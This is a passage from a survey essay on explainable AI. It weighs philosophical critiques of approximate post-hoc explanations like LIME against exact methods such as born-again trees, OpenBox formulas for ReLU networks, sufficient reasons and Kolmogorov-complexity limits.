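However, a weight of zero means different things in flagging and focusing. If LIME is flagging the important features, zero means that the feature makes no important difference, but if LIME is focusing on a neighbourhood, the feature may still make a large difference outside it. A reader who knows how large the neighbourhood is can reconcile the two readings, because a feature can be unimportant for similar applicants and important for others. But a list of features and weights doesn't show the neighbourhood, so most readers can't work out what the zero means.

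### "Ersatz understanding"

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues reject post-hoc explanations of medical AI. They argue that the reasons given by a surrogate are not necessarily the actual reasons for a prediction, or even causally related to it. Doctors then wrongly believe they understand the black box better, which the article calls "ersatz understanding". Explanations can also be unstable, since changing a few pixels of an image may produce a very different explanation that even experts cannot account for. When a system makes a mistake, an inaccurate explanation of its decision can hinder the investigation.

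Babic and colleagues think hospitals should still be able to use black boxes. Where accuracy matters most, as in detecting irregular heart rhythms, they want regulators to rely more on clinical trials. Doctors already prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials that led to their approval. For decisions about fairness, such as which patients get scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model even if it were less accurate. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Babic and Cohen still called explainable AI "fool's gold" in a 2023 paper.

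The charge that explanations have no causal relation to predictions is too strong for LIME, since running the black box on altered inputs is an experiment on it. If the surrogate fits the results well, it describes how changes to the input affect the output, but not the steps in between. Babic and colleagues want an understanding of the "inner workings" of a system, and LIME fails by that standard. Fleisher thinks people affected by a decision mostly need to know which factors led to it and how they could get a different result. He argues that the workings of each unit in a network would not be very illuminating for them.

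Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter compared surrogates with scientific models before Fleisher did, in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), and reached a sceptical conclusion. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and satellite navigation would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Engineers can use Newton's laws safely because they know these limits. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, people who receive an approximation of a black box likewise need to know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain, or they will find it incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst.

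One of their examples shows how a weighted sum can break down. Suppose someone identifies a creature as a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If told it has three wings, they would probably assume it had lost one. If told it has two, they might think it was a fly. To believe it was a spider, they would want to know that it had eight legs and no wings. A single weight for "number of wings" cannot represent this reasoning, because the effect of changing the number depends on the size of the change and on the number of legs.

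Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that experts who have tested an approximation can learn a lot from it. For other people, including those subject to a system's decisions, they prefer contrastive explanations, which describe a similar case with a different outcome. Suppose a lender's black box $f$ rejects a loan applicant with data $x$. The method looks for data $c$ as close as possible to $x$ for which $f(c) = T$, where $T$ is the desired output. The lender can tell the applicant, "If your income had been 2,000 euros higher, we would have approved the loan." This statement is exact, because the lender has run the black box on the altered data. But it covers only one alternative, which may be of no use to the applicant.

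In a footnote, Fleisher agrees that the contrastive method is promising, but answers Mittelstadt and colleagues' scepticism by citing philosophers who have shown that idealised models provide understanding. Mittelstadt and colleagues asked for the limits of the approximation to be known, and Fleisher himself counts the gas law's well-understood limits among its merits. By citing these philosophers, he answers a different claim, that an approximation can never explain anything.

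### When users do not know the limits

A hypothetical loan decision shows why the limits matter. A lender's model refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000 euros a year, except people with debts below 2,000 euros. One applicant earns 29,000 euros and owes 12,000. A local surrogate, fitted to similar applicants with debts between 9,000 and 15,000 euros, attributes the outcome to income and gives debt a weight of zero. Its output matches the lender's model for every one of these applicants. But the refused applicant has savings of 11,000 euros and could get the loan by paying off most of the debt, which the explanation suggests would make no difference.

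A physicist using the ideal gas law knows to expect errors at high pressure, but the loan applicant doesn't know that the surrogate fails at low levels of debt. Statistical mechanics predicts where the gas law will fail. No established theory does this for the surrogate, so even the lender may not know where it fails if the model is a network with hundreds of features.

The applicant doesn't need a complete list of the surrogate's errors, which would amount to an exact explanation when combined with the surrogate. Users of the gas law don't have such a list either, but they have a cautious rule about pressure and temperature. A similar rule for the surrogate would be "this explanation applies only to people who owe between 9,000 and 15,000 euros."

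Fleisher considers the related doubt that if nobody fully understands a black box, nobody can be sure that a surrogate's explanation of it is true. He replies that scientists also understand bat evolution and climate change only through imperfect models, which they trust because the models predict and explain well. He would judge surrogates by the same standards. A black box is easier to study than a bat population in one respect, since anyone with access can run it on as many inputs as they like. Developers can therefore look for a surrogate's limits, but applicants and patients usually cannot, so the reply helps them only if developers do this work and tell them the results.

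Fleisher admits that explanation methods often disagree with one another, that some are easy to manipulate, and that successful uses may be rare now. He concludes only that there is no objection in principle to post-hoc explanation. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, he added that treating explanations as idealised models can partly alleviate the problem of disagreement. For example, two methods might describe different causal patterns in the same black box and both be right. But users would still need to know which pattern each method describes.

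### Sullivan's test

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone doesn't disqualify an explanation, and asks how to tell a successful idealisation from a deceptive one. She compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, RIVM assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It later dropped the assumption because it placed disproportionate blame on farms. Both models contain falsehoods, but the Dutch one distorted something that affected the answer people wanted from it.

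Her framework examines five features of an idealisation:

- its purpose, such as understanding a decision or contesting it
- the scientific practice it belongs to, and the justification for that practice
- the ideals behind the practice, such as simplicity
- the rules that turn those ideals into a measure
- the way the explanation is presented to users

The same explanation can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. The imaginary lender's surrogate has 100 per cent fidelity to the model among similar applicants. It is adequate if the developer only wants to confirm that the model uses income, but not if the applicant wants to know how to get the loan, because it distorts a factor that matters to that question.

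Sullivan therefore doesn't treat low fidelity as a failure in itself, though she thinks several critics do. She cites tests in which the best feature-importance method only approached 85 per cent agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. In her view, whether this matters depends on which distortions cause the disagreement. Still, using the minimalist view as her standard, she finds that current methods are subject to "idealization failure", including both the leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations, the kind that Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer. She suggests remedies and does not reject post-hoc explanation.

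The minimalist view Sullivan adopts allows a model to distort only factors that make no difference, whereas Fleisher also permits leaving out factors that do make a difference, as in the bat model. By a strict minimalist standard, the bat model would fail too. Sullivan acknowledges that explanations of black boxes may be another kind of idealisation. A defender of LIME could therefore appeal to a more permissive standard, but would have to explain why the omitted factors don't matter for the user's purpose.

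### Awareness of departure

Oh accepts the main objection to post-hoc explanations, that they depart from the truth, but defends them on the condition that users have what the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig calls "awareness of departure". Users must know where and how an explanation differs from the truth, and the explanation must come with a clear statement of its scope. Oh calls this standard *bounded factivity*, or truth within acknowledged limits, but admits that the paper gives no measurable criteria for it and leaves open what bounds would be sufficient.

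The box-based surrogate partly meets the requirement because it gives no explanation outside stated ranges. LIME estimates how well its explanation fits altered copies of an input, which gives the size of the error near that input but not the conditions under which the error grows.

Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues (2024) of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of the study's best model highlighted nerve structures and two less-studied types of hormone-producing cell, rather than the insulin-producing beta cells researchers had expected. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue and found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

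The example shows that an inexact explanation can lead to a discovery, but the evidence for the discovery is the tissue measurements, which would support it even if the explanation had misdescribed the model. Babic and colleagues had already allowed for such cases by accepting that approximations may help researchers generate hypotheses to test. A patient given an explanation of a diagnosis has no comparable way to test it.

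Oh also argues that accepting a surrogate is like accepting an interpretable model, since the surrogate imperfectly represents a black box and the model imperfectly represents the world. But when an interpretable model makes the decision, people can read the rule it applied, even if that rule is a poor guide to the world. When a surrogate is wrong about an applicant, it misstates the rule the black box applied. Fleisher would regard this as a serious failing when the applicant is owed a justification. He holds that such an applicant must receive the true reason, and that telling someone their income was too low when the decision was based on something else violates their right to an explanation.

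### Whether explanations help people decide

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine mainly by pointing to their effects on users. They cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. When the system highlighted the regions that influenced its output, the radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the black box alone. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, Wang and Yin (2021) found that explanations helped people better predict how a model's output would change when the input changed.

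The second study is better evidence for Fleisher's view, because predicting the effect of a change is close to what he means by understanding. The radiologists might have improved just because the highlights prompted them to look again at a region, whether or not the system had used it. That would be a good reason to show the highlights, but it would not be evidence that anyone understood the system.

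Hatherley and colleagues also ask why explanations of AI should meet a higher standard than explanations from human experts, which can be biased and often misdescribe how the expert reached a judgement. Their own example suggests one reason: a manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about a change to their own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change the decision. The applicant with savings is in a similar position, since a false or incomplete reason is a poor guide to action.

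Some studies found no benefit from explanations, or even harm. Hatherley and colleagues report that people trusted a system about as much with empty explanations as with genuine ones, and that some teams of people and AI performed worse with explanations than without. They suggest safeguards, such as making users wait 30 seconds or form their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation. These safeguards may reduce overconfidence, but they do not tell users where an explanation fails.

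Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that even explanations that follow recommended practice can leave people open to deception, because people tend to trust them too much. The researchers demonstrated this in a user study. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes deliberate from unintentional deception, and traces deceptive explanations to technical limitations, human biases and organisational priorities as well as to malice.

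How much explanations help also varies by task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people made decisions with AI assistance. When participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations did not help, because they added little to what people could work out themselves. The paper recommends first testing how well people do without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what people lack.

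*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for identifying fake reviews, argues that explanations designed only to be faithful to a model may be unusable, while those designed only for people may have little connection with what the model did. An idealisation in Fleisher's sense has to be both usable and connected to what the model did, and a study that measures only whether people's decisions improve cannot detect whether that connection is missing.

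## The view that exact explanations exist

Rudin and Fleisher disagree about the value of inexact explanations, but both expect a readable explanation of a very complicated model to be wrong about some inputs. Researchers in optimisation and logic have challenged that expectation by computing provably correct explanations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys this work and presents exact surrogates as a response to Rudin's warning about approximate ones.

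An exact explanation can be a single decision tree that reproduces every output of a random forest, a list of linear formulas that does the same for some neural networks, or a set of feature values that guarantees one output of either kind of model. Computing any of these requires access to the model's internals, whereas LIME only needs to run the model. If a model is secret, only people with that access, such as its owner, can compute exact explanations of it by these methods.

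### One tree in place of a forest

A random forest returns the class that gets the most votes from its decision trees. In 1996, Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed replacing the forest with one "born-again" tree, trained on examples that the forest had labelled, much as TREPAN does with a network. Their tree only approximated the forest. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, instead looked for a tree $T$ that agrees with the forest $F$ everywhere,

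$$T(x) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathbb{R}^p$$

where $p$ is the number of features, and that is as small as possible. They measured a tree's size by its depth, which is the largest number of tests on any path, or by its number of leaves, the end points where the tree gives its answer.

A single decision tree can always reproduce a forest exactly. One can build it by attaching a copy of the forest's second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Every path runs through all the trees in turn, so the leaf where it ends determines all the votes. The depth is at most the sum of the original trees' depths. However, ten trees with eight leaves each would produce up to 8¹⁰ leaves, or about a billion, so the hard part is finding a small exact tree.

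Suppose that a forest consists of three trees, each with a single test on a number $x$. The tests are whether $x$ is above 2, above 4 and above 6. The three thresholds divide the number line into four intervals:

| Value of $x$ | Above 2? | Above 4? | Above 6? | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | No | No | No | No |
| Above 2, up to 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Above 4, up to 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
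| Above 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority changes only at 4, so the single test "is $x$ above 4?" gives the same answer as the forest for every number. The thresholds at 2 and 6 change individual votes but never the result.

With more features, the thresholds cut the space of inputs into boxes, which Vidal and colleagues call cells. The forest's answer is constant inside each cell, and this is why a finite computation can prove agreement on infinitely many inputs. A region is a rectangular block of cells. If $\Phi(R)$ is the smallest depth of a tree that is exact on region $R$, then

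$$\Phi(R) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the forest gives one answer throughout } R \\ \min_{s}\,\bigl[\,1 + \max\{\Phi(R_s^{-}),\, \Phi(R_s^{+})\}\,\bigr] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is any threshold that splits $R$, and $R_s^{-}$ and $R_s^{+}$ are the parts below and above it. In the example with three trees, splitting at 2 leaves an upper part that contains both answers and needs another test, so the total depth is 2. Splitting at 4 leaves two parts with one answer each, so the depth is 1. The algorithm stores the result for each region and reuses it whenever that region recurs, a technique called dynamic programming.

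The number of regions can be huge. If feature $j$ has $h_j$ thresholds, there are

$$\prod_{j=1}^{p} \frac{(h_j+1)(h_j+2)}{2}$$

regions. The three-tree example has ten. A forest of ten trees with seven tests each has up to 70 thresholds, and if these are spread evenly over ten features, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ regions. The algorithm avoids most of them because part of a region never needs a deeper tree than the whole. If the part below a threshold already needs at least as deep a tree as the part above it, moving the threshold up cannot help, since that only enlarges the lower part. The algorithm can then skip all the higher thresholds for that feature.

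Finding the smallest exact tree remains difficult despite these shortcuts. Vidal and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. Even checking whether a given tree agrees with a forest on every input is NP-hard. In their tests, the running time grew exponentially with the number of features.

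### How large the rebuilt trees are

Vidal and colleagues chose six data sets on which a forest was clearly more accurate than an ordinary decision tree. They divided numerical features into ten bands and trained forests of ten trees, each at most three tests deep. They repeated this on ten different splits of each data set. The table shows the average number of leaves. The exact trees were built to have as few leaves as possible.

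| Data set | Features | All trees in the forest | Smallest exact tree | Exact tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 61.1 | 890.1 | 23.1 |
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 12 | 46.7 | 37.1 | 11.4 |
| FICO (credit) | 17 | 47.3 | 39.2 | 12.0 |
| HTRU2 (pulsar signals) | 8 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 6.4 |
| Pima diabetes | 8 | 53.7 | 169.7 | 30.7 |
| Seeds | 7 | 55.7 | 214.6 | 14.2 |

On three of the six data sets, the exact tree had fewer leaves than the forest. In the best run, on HTRU2, a tree with three leaves computed the same function as a forest with at least 36. A person could memorise a tree that small. In one run on the FICO credit data, the exact tree had four leaves.

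A person can read the tree, and it gives the same answer as the forest for every possible input, so the claim that an explanation must be wrong is false for these forests. The result also confirms the other half of Rudin's dilemma, that an exact explanation makes the original model unnecessary, because a bank with the four-leaf tree could delete the forest and still make the same decisions.

The exact trees for the breast cancer forests, by contrast, had 890 leaves on average and 1,717 in one run, so they were harder to read than the ten small trees they replaced. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes on average for this data set and less than 20 seconds for each of the others. Vidal and colleagues also tried a faster version, which guarantees that the tree is exact but not that it is the smallest possible. It chooses each split from a random sample of 1,000 cells, and ends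 a branch only after an optimisation program has proved that the forest gives the same answer throughout the remaining region. This version took about a second or less per forest and produced trees with 20 per cent more leaves on average.

Many leaves of the exact trees cover combinations of feature values that appear in no training record. Some of these combinations are impossible, such as a pregnant man, but an exact tree has to reproduce the forest's predictions for them too. Vidal and colleagues therefore deleted every test that had no training records on one side. This reduced the average number of leaves from 227 to 16. For trees built to have minimum depth, average accuracy was 80.3 per cent after pruning, compared with 80.4 per cent for the forests.

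Pruning makes the tree an ordinary surrogate again, with no guarantee that it matches the forest on inputs outside the training data. It still matches on every training record, because each record follows the same path as before. Similar accuracy doesn't establish agreement, as TREPAN's results on the promoter data showed. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 95.3 to 94.6 per cent, so the pruned trees and the forests must have disagreed on at least 0.7 per cent of the test cases.

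Exact trees can grow too large to read, so Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024), in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, fix their tree's depth in advance, making it no deeper than the trees in the forest, and accept some disagreement with the forest. They choose the tree's tests to minimise these disagreements on the available data. To compensate for the limited depth, each test can use a weighted sum of several features, although they acknowledge that such tests are harder to interpret.

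Another exact approach keeps several trees instead of reducing the forest to one. Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Emine and colleagues (2025) that removes trees from a forest and reweights the votes of the rest without changing any output. A program searches for an input on which the reduced and original forests disagree, adds it as a constraint, recalculates the weights, and repeats the search until no disagreement remains. Because the result is still a forest, it may be no easier to understand than the original.

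### Exact formulas for regions of a network

A neural network doesn't consist of threshold tests on single features, but many networks have a structure that also allows exact formulas. Each unit in the network, called a neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

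$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A ReLU neuron is either on, passing its sum along, or off, contributing nothing. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, used this property to replace a network with a set of linear formulas. Consider a small network with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, meaning neurons between the input and the output:

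$$f(x) = \max(0,\, x-2) \;-\; 2\max(0,\, x-5)$$

Suppose that it answers "yes" when $f(x)$ is above 1. A region of the network is a set of inputs that switch the same neurons on, and within a region the formula for $f$ is linear:

| Region | Neurons on | Formula for $f(x)$ | When the answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ up to 2 | Neither | $0$ | Never |
| $x$ above 2, up to 5 | First only | $x - 2$ | $x$ above 3 |
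| $x$ above 5 | Both | $8 - x$ | $x$ below 7 |

The network therefore classifies every $x$ between 3 and 7 as "yes". Raising $x$ increases the output when $x$ is between 2 and 5 and reduces it when $x$ is above 5, and the exact formulas represent these two slopes separately. If LIME sampled closely and evenly around $x = 5$, the slopes would cancel out and LIME would give $x$ a weight of zero, even though the output depends only on $x$.

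The same reduction works for networks with many inputs and layers. With two hidden layers, the network's output scores are

$$W_3 D_2\bigl(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\bigr) + b_3$$

where each $W$ is a table of weights and each $b$ a list of constants. $D_1$ and $D_2$ record the state of each neuron, with a 1 for on and a 0 for off. These entries do not change within a region, so multiplying everything out leaves a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, $\hat{W}x + \hat{b}$. The region's boundaries are linear too, since each neuron switches on or off where its own weighted sum crosses zero. The region is therefore a flat-sided shape without dents, called a convex polytope.

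A network with $N$ hidden ReLU neurons has at most $2^N$ regions, one for each combination of on and off. The small network above could have four but has three, because its second neuron is never on while the first is off. Chu and colleagues' method, OpenBox, records only the regions that contain training examples. It runs the network on each example, notes which neurons are on, and stores the region's formula and boundaries if the combination is new. In a network with 2 inputs and 22 hidden neurons, the training data fell into 266 of a possible 4,194,304 regions. In a network with 10 hidden neurons that distinguished pictures of ankle boots from pictures of bags, it fell into 78 of a possible 1,024.

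Every formula that OpenBox returns is exact within its region, but the list omits regions that contain no training data. OpenBox can add such a region later, when an input falls into it. Chu and colleagues compared the method with LIME on 600 test images from each of two tasks. OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions every time. LIME's predictions differed from the network's, and the differences were large when the task was to tell coats from pullovers. Some of LIME's predictions fell outside the range from 0 to 1, although the network's outputs were probabilities. For about half the images, OpenBox gave the same explanation for the image and its nearest neighbour because both lay in the same region.

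Each stored formula also comes with the boundaries of the region where it holds. Mittelstadt and colleagues asked for explanations with known limits, and Oh for a clear statement of scope. In principle, the boundaries provide both. A loan applicant could check whether a planned change in income would take them out of the region, where the weights would no longer apply, but they would have to check an inequality for every neuron that forms part of the boundary.

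The main weakness of this exact explanation is that it is hard to read. Each picture in these experiments has 784 pixels, so a formula for telling boots from bags has 784 weights and a constant. The 78 formulas together contain about 61,000 numbers, about ten times as many as the network's 6,304 parameters, even before counting the boundaries and any regions without training data.

A single formula is easier to understand because people can view its weights as an image. Chu and colleagues found that the weights for ankle boots highlighted the ankle and heel, but those for coats and pullovers were cluttered. They obtained clearer images by training a new network under constraints that favoured non-negative weights and set many of them to zero. The new network was almost as accurate on the test images, at 86.7 per cent compared with 86.8 for the original. But the clearer images explain only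 the new network, so this approach is closer to Rudin's interpretable models than to post-hoc explanation.

OpenBox applies only to networks with piecewise linear activation functions, because a smooth curve has no regions with exact linear formulas. For a ReLU network of any size, a complete and exact list of formulas exists. This refutes the claim that every explanation must be wrong, but only if a list of formulas counts as an explanation regardless of its length. For a large network, the list would be too long for anyone to read, and nobody would want to use it in place of the network.

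### Sufficient reasons

Logicians have proposed exact explanations that cover less but say something true about one decision. A sufficient reason for a model's output is a set of the input's own feature values that fixes the output whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, so that removing any value from it would lose the guarantee. If $x$ is the input, $f$ the model and $S$ the set of features in the reason, the guarantee is

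$$\text{for every input } x': \quad \text{if } x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S, \text{ then } f(x') = f(x)$$

The literature has several names for this idea. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) lists "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation" among them.

For example, suppose a model takes three features, A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and returns the majority value. For the input 1, 1, 0 it returns 1. The values A = 1 and B = 1 guarantee this output, because at least two of the three features are then 1 whatever C is. Neither value is enough alone, since the other two features could both be 0. So "A = 1 and B = 1" is a sufficient reason for the output, and C is irrelevant to it.

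Dasgupta and colleagues tested conditions such as "the picture contains a zebra" on a sample of inputs. A condition is a sufficient reason only if the model gives the same output on every input that meets it, and showing this requires a proof.

In the earlier loan example, a local surrogate gave debt a weight of zero for an applicant who earned 29,000 euros and owed 12,000, which wrongly implied that debt didn't matter. A sufficient reason for the refusal has to include the debt, because someone with the same income and debts below 2,000 euros would get the loan.

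Strictly, that sufficient reason is "income is 29,000 and debt is 12,000", which covers only people with exactly those figures. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes *general* sufficient reasons, which are weaker conditions that need not tie a feature to one exact value. The lender could then say that an income below 30,000 euros with debts of 2,000 euros or more is enough for a refusal.

### Finding a sufficient reason and what it costs

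Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to compute sufficient reasons for any model that someone can write as a set of logical or numerical constraints. The procedure starts with all the input's feature values, which together certainly fix the output, and tries to remove them one at a time. For the majority model and the input 1, 1, 0, it goes as follows:

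1. Remove A = 1. The values B = 1 and C = 0 remain, and the output would be 0 if A were 0. Put A = 1 back.
2. Remove B = 1. The values A = 1 and C = 0 remain, and the output would be 0 if B were 0. Put B = 1 back.
3. Remove C = 0. The values A = 1 and B = 1 remain, and the output is 1 for either value of C. Leave C out.

At each step, a program called a solver looks for a counterexample, an input that has the remaining values but gets a different output. If the solver proves that none exists, the procedure permanently drops the value being tested. For a ReLU network, the constraints include an on-or-off variable for each hidden neuron, the same information that defines Chu and colleagues' regions. In the worst case, a single check on a network with 20 hidden neurons requires trying about a million combinations, although a solver can usually rule out many at once.

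The removal procedure needs only one check per feature, but each check can be very slow. It guarantees only that no value in its result is superfluous, so a different sufficient reason might be shorter. Finding the *shortest* sufficient reason is harder still, because the solver may have to consider exponentially many sets of features.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the procedure on 12 data sets with between 9 and 32 features, using networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. With the faster of two types of solver, finding a sufficient reason took less than a second on average for every data set. The reasons contained 60.5 per cent of the features on average. In the congressional voting data, an average of 4.6 of the 16 votes was enough to fix the network's prediction of a politician's party. For one data set about cars, it took 20 of the 25 features. For some inputs in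 several data sets, the procedure could not remove any features.

Images were much harder. For networks that told two handwritten digits apart in pictures of 784 pixels, finding one sufficient reason took about 53 seconds, and the reason contained 64 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 500. The solvers failed to find the shortest reason for any picture within an hour. The result also depended on the order in which the procedure tried to remove pixels. When it began at the top left and ended at the bottom right, it kept mostly the bottom part of the picture. Starting from the edges or with the dark pixels gave different reasons. All these reasons were correct, but Ignatiev and colleagues admit that some gave users no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit.

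These networks were tiny even by 2018 standards, with at most about 16,000 settings. Vidal and Ferry say solvers have improved by a factor of between a thousand and a million since the early 2000s. They report efficient ways to compute sufficient reasons for random forests and for boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. But they still call scalability an important challenge and say the size of modern deep networks limits the direct use of such optimisation methods.

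Sufficient reasons are long partly because they must hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Exact trees are large for the same reason. A picture of a "1" needs hundreds of fixed pixels because the solver could otherwise fill in the rest with any pattern that the network classifies as a "3", even one that no person could have written.

Some researchers therefore require agreement only on plausible inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe two such methods from 2026 for reducing forests. Yajima and Matsui guarantee the same outputs only for inputs that resemble the data closely enough, and Akkerman and colleagues also require the original forest to be confident about the input. This allows a smaller forest, but the guarantee no longer covers people with unusual records or those close to the cutoff for acceptance, who may have the most reason to question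 a decision.

### True explanations and complete ones

In the majority model, the input 1, 1, 0 has only one sufficient reason, but the input 1, 1, 1 has three: "A = 1 and B = 1", "A = 1 and C = 1", and "B = 1 and C = 1". An explanation that gives only the first is true but leaves out the other two, so a reader might wrongly conclude that changing A to 0 would reverse the output. The output would stay the same, because B and C would still form a majority.

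*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) distinguishes sufficient reasons, which answer "Why this output?", from contrastive explanations, which answer "Why not another?" by identifying what would have to change. Changing an output requires breaking all its sufficient reasons. For the input 1, 1, 1, this means changing at least two of the three values, which can't be worked out from a single reason.

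Listing all the reasons may not be practical. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) notes that one decision sometimes has a very large number of them. *Logic for Explainable AI* combines them into the "complete reason", a condition that holds whenever at least one of the decision's sufficient reasons holds. But the complete reason for one decision may not describe the whole model. For the input 1, 1, 0, the complete reason is "A = 1 and B = 1". This doesn't cover the input 1, 0, 1, where the model returns the same output for a different reason.

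An exact tree and a sufficient reason can also give different explanations of the same decision. A tree for the majority model might test A first, then B, and then C if A and B differ. The input 1, 0, 1 follows a path with three conditions, A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. The path is correct, but B = 0 did not contribute to the output, so the sufficient reason is "A = 1 and C = 1". *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) cites results showing that even decision trees built to be as small as possible need sufficient reasons to explain their decisions. So a person who can read the whole model may still not know which facts were enough to decide a case.

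A sufficient reason avoids Rudin's dilemma because it is correct wherever it applies but too incomplete to replace the model. The single refusal rule in her loan example has both properties.

Someone who knows all three sufficient reasons for the output 1 in the majority model can work out every output, because any input that meets none of them must get a 0. The three reasons together are therefore an exact surrogate. Each reason is true on its own, but only the complete set can replace the original model for making predictions.

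## How simple an exact explanation can be

Exact surrogates vary enormously in size. One random forest, trained on pulsar data, had an exact tree with three leaves, while the exact formulas for a small image network contained more numbers than the network itself. Whether people can read an exact explanation of a given model therefore depends on how short the shortest one is. Mathematicians have a measure for this called Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function:

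$$K(f) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p, x) = f(x) \text{ for every input } x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is a computer that can run any program, $p$ is a program and $|p|$ is its length in bits. A function that returns "no" for a billion inputs has a program of a few characters. If coin tosses decide the billion outputs instead, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the list of outputs.

The choice of programming language has only a limited effect on the length of an exact explanation. Anyone can translate a Python program into C by adding a Python interpreter written in C, so the two lengths differ by at most the size of the interpreter, whatever the function. This constant is negligible for a function that needs a billion bits, but it may be larger than an explanation short enough to read.

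No general procedure can calculate $K(f)$. Writing a program for $f$ proves that $K(f)$ is at most that program's length, but a shorter program that nobody has found might exist.

### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to argue that simple explanations of complex models must contain errors. The central result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, covers any model $f$ and explanation $g$:

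$$\text{if } K(g) < K(f) - c, \text{ then } f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for some input } x$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the computer $U$. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose that $g$ is simpler than $f$ in this sense but gives the same output on every input.
2. The shortest program for $g$ then also computes $f$.
3. So $K(f)$ is at most $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption that $g$ is simpler.

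The proof is correct and doesn't need the constant, since both complexities are measured on the same computer. But it is close to a restatement of the definition. Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a function, however the function is written. If $f$ and $g$ agree on every input, they are the same function, so their shortest programs have the same length. It follows that functions of different complexity must differ on some input, but this doesn't tell us how complex any particular function is.

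Rao concludes that no representation simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly. This is true if "the model itself" means the shortest program for its function. But the model people cannot read is a network with millions of weights, which may be longer than that program, so an exact explanation simpler than the network may still exist.

### A network's weights are only one description

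A network's weights are one description of its function, and often a very long one. A million weights of 32 bits each take up 32 million bits. This length gives an upper bound on the function's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(f)$, because a short program can read the weights and run the network, but it doesn't give a lower bound. An engineer could double the size of the network by adding neurons and multiplying their outputs by zero. The description would be longer, but the function and $K(f)$ would stay the same.

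The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an exact explanation much shorter than the network. If a deep network agreed with Rudin's four-line rule list on every defendant, $K(f)$ would be no larger than the length of a program containing those four lines. The born-again trees show that real forests can sometimes be compressed in this way.

Rao derives formulas for upper bounds on the complexity of common kinds of model, including networks. A later result, that the error of an explanation of fixed size must grow with the size of the model, relies on treating these bounds as exact values. The padded network is a counterexample because it can grow without limit while the same short explanation still matches it perfectly.

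Counting programs gives a better reason to expect some functions to be complex. There are at most $2^{k+1}-1$ programs of $k$ bits or fewer, so at most that many functions can have complexity $k$ or less. A model with 20 yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output has 1,048,576 possible inputs and could compute any of $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different functions. Fewer than one in a million of these functions has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the full list of its outputs.

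But training doesn't choose among these functions at random. Networks can predict new cases only because the data they learn from contain regularities. Abu-Mostafa (1986), in *The Complexity of Information Extraction*, described decision problems based on natural data, such as pattern recognition, as partially random in Kolmogorov's sense. If so, a network that recognises objects well may have to reproduce a lot of detail that no short program can generate, though much less than a random function would have.

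### Complexity that comes from the task

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, base their argument on the task instead of the network's size. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, people can understand the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour. They don't define what people can understand beyond assuming that an explanation must be short, since people can read and remember a limited amount.

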